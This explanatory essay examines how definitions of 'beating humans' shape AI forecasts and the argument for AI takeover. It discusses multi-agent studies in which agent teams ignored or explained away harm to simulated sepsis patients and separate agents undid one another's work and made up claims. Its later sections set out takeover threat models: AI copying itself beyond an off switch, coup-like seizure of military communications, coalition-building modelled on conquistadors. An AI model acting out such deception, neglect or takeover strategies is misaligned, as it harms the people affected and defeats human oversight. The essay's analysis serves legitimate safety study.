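If the correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.1, ten copies are equivalent to about five independent judges, a thousand copies to 9.9, and a million to ten. Copies of one model had exactly the same training, so their errors are probably more correlated than people's.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment on the related problem that identical agents often make the same choice when they ought to spread out. The nine agents in each group saw the same record of past results, and each then chose where to send a request. A group could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups, each agent also saw a number, which was either the same for all nine or different for each.

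| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Google's Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

Overall, the agents chose option A about equally often with shared numbers and with different ones, but the choices were spread differently among the groups. Nine of the Sol groups completed all eight jobs when their members had different numbers, and none did when their members shared a number. Anthropic's Haiku didn't benefit from different numbers because it chose A every time.

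So a change that takes very little effort can stop some copies from interfering with one another, but it would not help if every copy lacked the same piece of knowledge.

### Teams that lose track of safety

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, and repeated the comparison with five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 invented patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 more, 28 of which were for patients with sepsis.

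Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a patient with untreated sepsis would die. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, and even a perfect choice of those 27 brings the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

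The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times. With every model, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did.

| Model | Change in share of cases caught | Extra cases missed, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points | About 17 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | About 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | About 10 |
| Opus 4.1 | About −5 points | About 1 |
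| Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 point | Fewer than 1 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another task in the study. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that one can't forecast how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent using the same model.

The paper attributes much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Another model read the agents' records to see whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed that it harmed patients, and whether any had fixed it. Agents in teams were less likely to check, and when they did find a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Each had been told to write one part of the program and mostly kept to that part.

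Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole program and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. Teams organised this way treated patients about as cautiously as a single agent did.

A program that treats fewer patients saves money, so the teams did worse on one goal and generally better on the other. The results therefore are not evidence that teams are less able, but they do show that nobody can predict what a group will do by studying one copy and multiplying. Because better organisation closed the gap, diffusion of responsibility is a weak reason to expect large groups of AIs to always work badly.

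### Agents that work for different people

All the copies in a developer's deployment work for customers who want different things, so they usually aren't a team. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when such agents have to share a resource such as a calendar, a budget or a codebase. In each scenario, either one agent served all the users or each user had a separate agent. Some of the separate agents could message one another and others could not.

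Separate agents produced worse results for the group than the single agent did in every setting. They failed completely in two settings when they couldn't exchange messages, and still did substantially worse when they could. When the agents were personal assistants, for instance, the single agent fulfilled the request under test about twice as often. Paliskara and colleagues saw larger teams stall, and saw agents undo one another's actions and make up claims.

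Karnofsky says little about how hundreds of millions of AIs would coordinate, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to one another. The agents in *Worse Together* could also exchange messages, but this didn't close the gap, and they still got in one another's way. However, they had different users to satisfy, whereas Karnofsky assumes that his AIs all share an aim, which would remove one of the main causes of this interference.

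Karnofsky's chip-based estimate of the total number of AI copies includes the AIs that people would be using to defend themselves. If those AIs stayed loyal, they would count on the human side, and their numbers would make humanity stronger. Whether all the world's copies belong on one side therefore depends on what they are trying to do, which can't be estimated from chips.

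## How predicted dates depend on who must be beaten

Forecasters can use chip sales to estimate roughly how many copies of an AI could run next year. It is harder to predict when each copy will beat people, and forecasters often mean different people. Ajeya Cotra warns in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until their median date, the date by which they give even odds of it arriving.

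Cotra's own forecasts for AI research vary by about three years depending on the milestone. At what Cotra calls *adequacy*, AI agents could make at least some progress with no people involved. At *parity*, research would slow down more without the AIs than without the people. At *supremacy*, research would speed up if the people left. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year.

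### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has largely given up the term "AGI". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses these milestones instead:

| Milestone | What the AI must do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace the researchers too, choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the company's top researcher |
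| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Two of these milestones set the margin as a multiple of a gap between people, so the group needs a way to measure gaps. It uses ranks. Imagine an endless supply of people like the real ones, perhaps from parallel Earths, and find the share of them that the AI beats. The AI's position, s, is the point on a bell curve with that share below it, in standard deviations from the median. An ASI must then satisfy

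s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × (s(best human) − s(median professional))

The median is at zero, so the AI has to be three times as far above it as the best human is. If a million people have trained for a task, the best of them should be about 4.9 standard deviations above the median, and an ASI would have to be at 14.6. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the targets are far apart:

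| Target | Standard deviations above the median | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 1.3 | 119 |
| Best of a million people (TED-AI) | 4.9 | 173 |
| ASI | 14.6 | 319 |

The formula defines a score of 319 exactly, but only about one person in 10^48 would reach it. No such person has ever lived, so testers could not confirm that an AI had reached this level by ranking it against real people.

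Under the formula, the target also rises with the size of the comparison class. In a company with 100 researchers, the best is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, so a Superintelligent AI Researcher must reach 7.5 standard deviations. If the company grows to 10,000 researchers with the same distribution of talent, the best is at 3.9 and the AI must reach 11.6, so an AI that qualified before the company grew could stop qualifying.

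For ASI, the group avoids much of this problem by defining the median professional as the median a profession would have if everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, had trained for it. Rare and common professions then draw on the same pool. This probably lowers the bar for surgery, because medical schools select their students and the real median surgeon is better than the hypothetical one.

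The group's model treats an AI as a TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of American remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. But to replace an accountant, an AI only has to do the job about as well as that accountant, not as well as the best one. So an AI might pass this test while still being worse than top experts at most tasks.

The faster AI improves itself, the less the choice of milestone changes the predicted date. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that less than a year would separate the Automated Coder from ASI, and a 60% chance that less than three years would. If improvement is that fast, confusing the two causes a fairly small error in the date, even though ASI is much more capable. His figures also leave a 40% chance that the error would be three years or more.

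### The November 2026 forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest of the group, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

In the new forecast, a SAR exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone, with no human researchers, than on a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. The AI therefore has to beat a team, but one without the AI tools that researchers now use every day. This is close to Cotra's parity, which also compares AI without people to people without AI. At this point, people and AI together might still get better results than AI alone, although the 2025 definition describes a SAR as making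 all human researchers obsolete.

Lifland and colleagues' target is harder than Cotra's because it compares AI with the world's best researchers rather than with the company's own staff. They still expect it to be met sooner, so the difference in definitions can't explain why their date is earlier.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's November report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR combined the results of many tests into a single score and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure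 Lifland and colleagues use.

This figure is unreliable because METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, the same 80% share would mean that AI had sped up progress by only 8%. METR also stressed that the 80% was a guess.

Still, the forecasts for a SAR don't all depend on the 1.7 figure. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives mid to late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. For the same target, these methods give dates less than a year and a half apart.

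People who read the same evidence and use the same definition can still disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also called both a SAR and a TED-AI forms of "superintelligence", a word the AI Futures Project reserves for the machine that would score 319. A reader who applied the group's definition to his wording would think he was predicting something much more extreme.

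### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Its panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

The panel's target was a commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The professionals' performance is fixed at its 2025 level, and the AI may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

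The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

News reports can easily omit the words "assuming that happened". Someone who held all the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. That chance would not reach 50% until about 2057, if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

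| | TED-AI | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Top human experts | The 90th percentile of professionals |
| Range of tasks | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on 95% of US remote jobs | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Conditions | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
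| Forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | About 20% by 2039 |

The panel gave a lower probability for a date more than a decade later, even though beating the 90th percentile is a lower standard than beating the best. If forecasts depended only on which people the AI had to beat, the panel's date should have been earlier.

Some of the panel's other conditions are stricter. An AI that failed at a single occupation, such as psychotherapy, would not qualify, whereas the TED-AI test lets it fail at 5% of jobs. The cost limit could also delay the date, but probably not by decades. An AI that cost 500 times as much as a person would be 100 times over the limit. If the cost of a fixed AI workload fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume, that AI would meet the limit in under three and a half years.

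It is also unclear which target the panelists had in mind. A footnote in the institute's article describes the milestone as the first year a commercial AI outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best person, but no longer requires the AI to cover every occupation. The panelists were also predicting what most of their colleagues would agree on, and people can take years to agree that AGI exists. In January 2026, for instance, Planned Obsolescence disputed the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition.

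The panel answered six months before METR's report, so it couldn't take the report into account, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Kokotajlo also made his forecast before the report, and he gave even odds of a SAR before 2029, about two decades earlier than the panel's median date for AGI. A SAR is a narrower target, but the group expects AI that can do AI research to improve quickly at everything else. Predicted dates probably depend more on whether forecasters share that expectation than on whether they require the 90th percentile or the best.

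Recent results suggest that the panel was too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and AI experts less so. This is a good reason to expect AGI, as the panel defined it, before 2050, though we can't tell how many years earlier from errors over 18 months.

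### All tasks and all occupations

The effect of wording is easier to isolate when a survey asks similar people about different targets at the same time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports one such survey, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The journal article appeared in October 2025, but the researchers answered in 2023, so their dates are best read as what the field expected then.

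They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. For all human occupations to become fully automatable, the equivalent date was 2116. Sarma and colleagues compare these dates with those from the previous year's survey:

| Year of survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Every occupation is automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
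| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines outperform people at every task, it should be possible to automate every occupation. The date in the last column should therefore be no later than the one beside it, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the question asked when occupations would become automatable, which can happen long before anyone automates them. Perhaps "task" makes people think of translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a nurse does in a year.

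This result shows how much wording matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison class. Neither question specifies which humans AI must beat, and the main difference between them is that one is about tasks and the other is about whole jobs. To test the comparison class directly, researchers could randomly assign people to predict when AI will beat either the median professional or the best one in every occupation.

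Grace and colleagues did use random assignment to test another effect of wording. They asked half the respondents in how many years the chance of human-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both questions are about the same event, so a consistent person should give the same forecast either way. According to Sarma and colleagues, such *framing effects* can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. That is about as large as the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but much smaller than the 69-year gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

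Predicted dates also depend on who is asked. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports an earlier forecasting survey whose participants gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 17 years earlier than the median from Grace's researchers, although the target is also easier because it excludes physical tasks. The participants' short-term accuracy doesn't settle which of them to believe about the longer term, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

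Asking Grace's questions again would help separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of who answers. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called the 2023 survey the most recent large one of its kind. Its respondents had not yet seen AI do a growing share of the research at AI companies or help a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. They might now give much earlier dates for both tasks and occupations.

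## What each comparison class does to the argument for takeover

Forecasters try to predict when an AI will beat certain people at certain tasks. Anyone who goes on to argue that this AI could take control needs another step. The argument usually has the following form, with a gap, X, for the people the AI must beat:

1. *Capability premise:* AI will exceed X at power-relevant tasks.
2. *Power premise:* Whatever exceeds X at those tasks can overcome the people who resist it.
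3. *Conclusion:* AI could take over.

*Power-relevant tasks* are those where being better than others helps in gaining control over them, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking, weapons research and earning money. The conclusion follows for any X, as long as X means the same people in both premises. It is only about what AI could do, and an AI that could take over might never try.

### Five ways to fill the gap

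If the comparison class is skilled professionals, as in DeepMind's levels, the evidence for the capability premise is good for some tasks and poor for others. On hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run, although nobody was actively defending the network and the models' safeguards were off. The evidence on earning money is mixed, because GPT-5.5 did very well on OpenAI's test of office work but badly on freelance projects.

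Strategy is harder to judge, because nobody can rerun an election or a war to see whether another plan would have worked better. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Much of the work of gaining power is also open-ended, so scores on checkable tasks probably overstate how close AI is to beating professionals at that work.

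The power premise is very weak for this comparison class. A government under attack would have thousands of security engineers, many of them better than the typical security engineer. The argument therefore also needs the premises that very many copies of the AI are running, that they cooperate, and that they share the aim of taking over.

If X is the people who do most paid work, as in OpenAI's charter, the capability premise also needs the added assumption that skill at paid work carries over to power-relevant tasks. The power premise needs a different assumption, that employers will have put AI in charge of things like payrolls and power stations and will be unable to take back control.

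Good and Bostrom compare AI with the best individual human. AI has beaten the best of three specialists at designing research experiments, but there is no similar evidence for political persuasion or military planning, and people don't agree on who is best at them. The power premise again depends on there being many copies of the AI, unless the outcome depends on who is the single best performer. That might be true of some parts of a takeover, such as deceiving the one official who knows a password, but keeping control of a country's electricity supply takes work in thousands of places at once.

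The best evidence that AI can outperform an expert collective comes from mathematics, where it has solved problems that whole fields had failed to solve, often with some human guidance. Nobody has shown comparable results in strategy or persuasion. The power premise looks much stronger for this comparison class, but the experts in DeepMind's definition have only the technology of 2010, while a real intelligence agency has today's. A large country could also assemble many groups of 20,000 experts. So the argument still needs the premise that the AI's lead is big enough to make up for its opponents' better tools and greater numbers.

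If X is civilization, meaning all of humanity working together, no evidence from 2026 comes close to supporting the capability premise, but the power premise is nearly true by definition. If a machine were better than everyone combined at every power-relevant task, it is hard to see what the people resisting it could do better. Bostrom's six superpowers are a version of this idea. The machine could still lose because people start with the armies, the data centres and the off switches, just as a chess grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks will probably lose to a decent club player. The machine would need time to turn its skill into resources.

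### The trade between the premises

A demanding X makes the power premise easier to believe and the capability premise harder. Here are invented estimates that someone might give for some future date.

| X | Chance that AI exceeds X | Chance that it could then take over | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled professionals | 95% | 21% | 20% |
| The best individual | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| An expert collective | 40% | 45% | 18% |
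| Civilization | 16% | 95% | 15% |

Estimates in the last column contradict each other if they rise from one row to the next. An AI that exceeds civilization at these tasks also exceeds the best individual, so the 20% for the best individual already includes every case in the 15% for civilization. The estimates can fall, because an AI might be able to take over without exceeding civilization.

Now suppose the same person says that AI will almost certainly be "smarter than humans" (95%) and that anything "smarter than humans" could almost certainly overpower them (95%). Multiplying the two gives a 90% chance that AI could take over, although no row of the table gives more than 20%. But "humans" means skilled professionals in the first claim and civilization in the second, so the argument is invalid, since both claims could be true and the conclusion false. For example, the imagined AI that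 outperformed every chemist and lawyer but lost to the drug company would be "smarter than humans" in the first sense but unable to overpower anyone.

The argument becomes valid again with a premise that connects the two groups, such as "an AI that exceeds the best individual will go on to exceed civilization". Good tries to support such a premise with his intelligence explosion, and Bostrom with his account of the crossover. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies could also help support one. On the table's figures, the connecting premise has a 20% chance (16 ÷ 80) of being true, so the whole argument comes to 80% × 20% × 95%, or 15%, the same as the figure for civilization.

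Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, found this mistake in the usual case for worrying about AI. She wrote that the case treats surpassing an individual's mental abilities as enough to match humanity's ability to gain power. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argued that existing work already answers her objections or that a slight change to the argument removes them. The obvious change here is to compare AI with civilization in both premises. This removes the mistake but replaces a capability premise that may soon be true with one that nobody is close to demonstrating.

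### Intelligence and power

People often defend the power premise by comparing species. They argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would control the fate of humans. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) answered this kind of argument by pointing out that elephants are much cleverer than mice but don't rule them.

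Grace found a similar pattern among people. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Like Chollet, she thinks people are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries.

But AI can benefit from that sharing too. Grace's best guess is that AI will easily beat people at coordinating and at extracting information from humanity's shared stock.

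A narrower definition avoids Davis's objection almost entirely. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) focuses on AI that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that "grant significant power in today's world", such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The AI must also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect them, but it doesn't have to be an AGI or a superintelligence. Elephants fall far short of this definition, so their lack of power over mice is no evidence about an AI that meets it.

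Carlsmith calls his threshold closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, though, and doubts that any threshold is both. In 2021 he put the chance that systems meeting it would be possible and affordable by 2070 at about 65%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then at only about 5%. That implies about an 8% chance (5 ÷ 65) of catastrophe if such systems become possible and affordable by then. The 8% depends not only on the power premise but also on whether people would deploy the systems and whether the systems would seek power. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%.

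Davis also objected to the idea that Bostrom's superintelligence could "easily resist and outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people". MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that this and other claims Davis attacked are stronger than Bostrom's. For example, Bostrom never wrote that intelligence can produce omnipotence. But his takeover scenario does involve a machine vastly more intelligent than humanity combined, and such a machine probably could outsmart eight billion people. Davis's objection is more convincing as a doubt about the capability premise, that anyone will build one.

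### What one mind could add

Grace's best example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest scientist of the time, worked on it. She argues that if a new weapon took that many people that long, one should not expect something slightly smarter than a single person to build a better one.

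That is right about a single copy, but it matters less if there are many. If "several years" means three, the project took 300,000 person-years of work. Karnofsky's 317 million copies could put in that many hours in about two hours. But they could not build a bomb in that time, because much of the project's work was building and running enormous factories. The copies would also have to obtain uranium without anyone noticing. Grace says whether AI systems could take over probably depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it they direct at taking over. A few von Neumanns almost certainly couldn't do it, and the equivalent of a million civilizations probably could.

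In a footnote, Grace gives an exception. Suppose several people can solve mathematical problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole can't solve it either, so the first AI that can is only slightly better than the best person but better than all of humanity at that task. If some tasks that matter for gaining power are like this, a modest lead over the best individual would be enough. Finding a flaw in an encryption method that protects most of the world's banks might be an example. Anyone who found it could use it at once, and a thousand slightly weaker mathematicians might never find it.

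Even a very capable AI may start with no money, legal rights or trusted allies. Grace points out that when an AI does useful work, its owner gets paid, so the AI doesn't necessarily grow richer or more powerful. Employers also have a reason to prefer people, because they can't be sure what an AI's values are. Davis thought people could keep control by building an off switch into the hardware where the machine couldn't reach it.

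An off switch works only while the AI stays on the hardware that the switch controls. Carlsmith notes that an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers could be very hard to remove. He also doubts that people who mistrusted an AI would refuse its help for long. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and can design vaccines and winning election campaigns, but might seize power if they got the chance. When the next pandemic came, people would be under great pressure to let the chimpanzees help. Politicians who refused their advice would lose to those who took it. This seems a realistic account of how an untrusted AI could gain influence, and it depends more on the AI being useful than on it being superior at strategy.

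### Opponents who have AI of their own

The power premise is weaker if "the people who resist" have AI too. Grace calls human-level ability "a moving target" because people keep getting better tools. An AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. Carlsmith agrees that an AI could beat the best individuals by a wide margin and still not beat the best groups equipped with the best technology, including AI that does what its users want.

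Whether people are counted with their AI tools affects every X in the earlier table. A bank's security team with a strong AI may be a harder opponent than a thousand experts without one. "Civilization" could mean people alone or people with all their machines, and the capability premise is much harder to satisfy if the machines count. If humanity's tools include AI systems as good as the hostile one, the hostile AI might never exceed humanity.

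This reply has limits. Grace thinks an AI that acts for itself would still have an advantage over a person using AI as a tool when events move quickly, because a person takes time to ask a question and read the answer. That delay hardly matters for a large one-off decision, such as which vaccine to develop, but it may decide the outcome of a cyberattack. Davis argued that a slower machine can do anything a machine ten times as fast can do if it has ten times as long, but a defender who takes ten times as long to respond may lose the network.

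Defenders may also have to accept weaker AI. Carlsmith notes that if making an AI safe costs money or reduces its ability, careful people will be at a disadvantage against those who use riskier systems. And if a company defends itself with copies of the model that is attacking it, those copies may share the attacker's aims and blind spots.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want many kinds of defence besides making AI systems share human aims. They say resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected of these.

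A simple example shows why resilience matters. Suppose an AI attacks a hundred power companies and each has a 99% chance of keeping it out. If the results are independent, the chance that all hundred keep it out is 0.99^100, or 37%, so there will probably be at least one blackout. But the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in ten million, so an attacker who can cause a blackout is very far from controlling the grid. If all the companies run the same software and one flaw defeats it, however, there could be a 1% chance that they all fail. Using different systems would protect the country far better than slightly lowering the risk at each company.

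Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who assume superintelligence will be all-powerful and so ignore the organisations, regulations and habits that slow down change. In the argument with X, these people have set X to civilization, or something even stronger, which makes the power premise true by definition. The criticism is fair. However, some of these obstacles would slow down a law-abiding company much more than a hostile AI. Regulators can make a drug company wait for a clinical trial, for example, but a hostile AI could ignore them. Physical obstacles, such as the time it takes to build a factory, affect both.

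Calling resilience neglected also implies that much of it doesn't exist yet. So resilience is a good reason to think that the power premise could become false for a given AI if people prepared, but a weaker reason to think that the premise is false now.

### Humanity never acts as one

The objections so far mostly make a takeover look harder. But the people resisting one wouldn't all cooperate, so an AI might not have to beat all of civilization. Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that a conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He discusses Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean, Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru, who all conquered large territories with small forces in the early sixteenth century.

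In Kokotajlo's view, none of them had an overwhelming technological advantage. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo instead describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. According to a comment below the talk, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

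Suppose a force of strength 1 faces ten armies, with strengths of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. Together the armies are 2,046 times as strong as the force. The force can defeat an army up to twice as strong as itself, and half of the losing side then joins it. If it fights the armies one at a time, from weakest to strongest, its strength doubles with every victory and it can beat them all. If the two weakest armies unite at the start, they are six times as strong as the force and defeat it.

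In this model, such a conqueror also needs a lot of luck. If the force has an 80% chance of winning each battle, its chance of winning all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Cortés and Pizarro both came close to disaster, and Kokotajlo says that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes.

Disease is another reason for caution. Smallpox killed a great many people in Mexico and Peru, and it is hard to say how the Spaniards would have done without it. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's success around the Indian Ocean, but he mainly captured ports, which is much less than controlling whole societies. No conqueror has ruled the whole world, even though success usually brings more soldiers and money, and large empires have tended to split.

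Coups are probably a closer parallel for an AI inside a government. In 1969 about 70 soldiers, mostly young officers, overthrew the king of Libya with almost no bloodshed. They didn't need to be stronger than the Libyan state, because they already belonged to its army, acted before anyone could organise against them, and gave orders that other people obeyed. An AI would need a similar position, such as running a country's military communications. A coup also captures only one state, and other states can react.

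These cases suggest that *the strongest coalition that forms in time* is a better X for the power premise than any of the five above. Whoever exceeds that coalition wins, almost by definition, even if a united humanity would be far stronger. The coalition might be a single ministry caught off guard or an alliance of most of the world's governments, depending on how early people notice the danger and whether they trust one another. A conqueror could therefore start without a decisive strategic advantage and acquire one by winning smaller contests.

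Warnings make a large coalition more likely. Carlsmith expects that early, clumsy attempts by AI systems to gain power could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. He also thinks a more capable AI would be better at predicting which attempts people would catch, so warnings might become rarer as the danger grew, and people could mistake the lack of warnings for success.

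Disunity could weaken the AI side too. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to treating AI as something like a separate species. If AI systems have different aims, or just different owners, some of them may side with people. Carlsmith replies in effect that AI systems needn't unite to leave people without a say. No single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in how it is run. The parallel is worrying but incomplete, because people could ally with some AI systems against others, which chimpanzees can't do with humans.

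Carlsmith's own conclusion depends on stronger conditions. He thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems sought power against people's wishes and drove most scientific and economic growth. People would then have few strong AI allies.

### Losing control without a contest

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions to replace people with AI. This would be a loss of control in METR's broad sense, but not a takeover, since no AI would have to deceive or defeat anybody.

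The relevant X here is the worker an employer could hire instead at the going wage, not the best strategist alive or the expert collective. Suppose an AI keeps a shop's accounts slightly worse than a bookkeeper does, but for 5% of the wages. Many shops would switch to it, even though it would lose a blind comparison of quality like the one in OpenAI's test. The AI doesn't have to exceed X at the task if it is good enough and much cheaper.

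The power premise changes as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need them. About 60% of America's national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of its GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have a reason to educate the public and avoid making too many enemies. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would have much less reason to care what its citizens thought.

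Competition would drive the process, because a company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Voters might notice and ask the government to protect human jobs, but the companies that gained from AI would be using their growing wealth to influence the same government. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough for each AI to do what its designers intend, because an obedient AI would still replace the worker its owner asked it to replace.

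Disempowerment can be *relative*, in which people stay well off but lose influence, or *absolute*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and people spend 70 of it on themselves. The economy then grows to 2,000 while people's spending doubles to 140. Their share has fallen from 70% to 7%, so companies have far less reason to make what people want. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy, people might no longer be able to afford enough of either.

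This danger depends on how much necessary work only people can do, so it doesn't begin when AI passes OpenAI's test of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything, so people could be earning more than ever when AI passes the test. A great deal of necessary work still requires people. Robots, for instance, are too expensive to replace them at most physical tasks.

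*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving after it had replaced half of all workers, employers and governments would still need the other half, and the argument would be much weaker.

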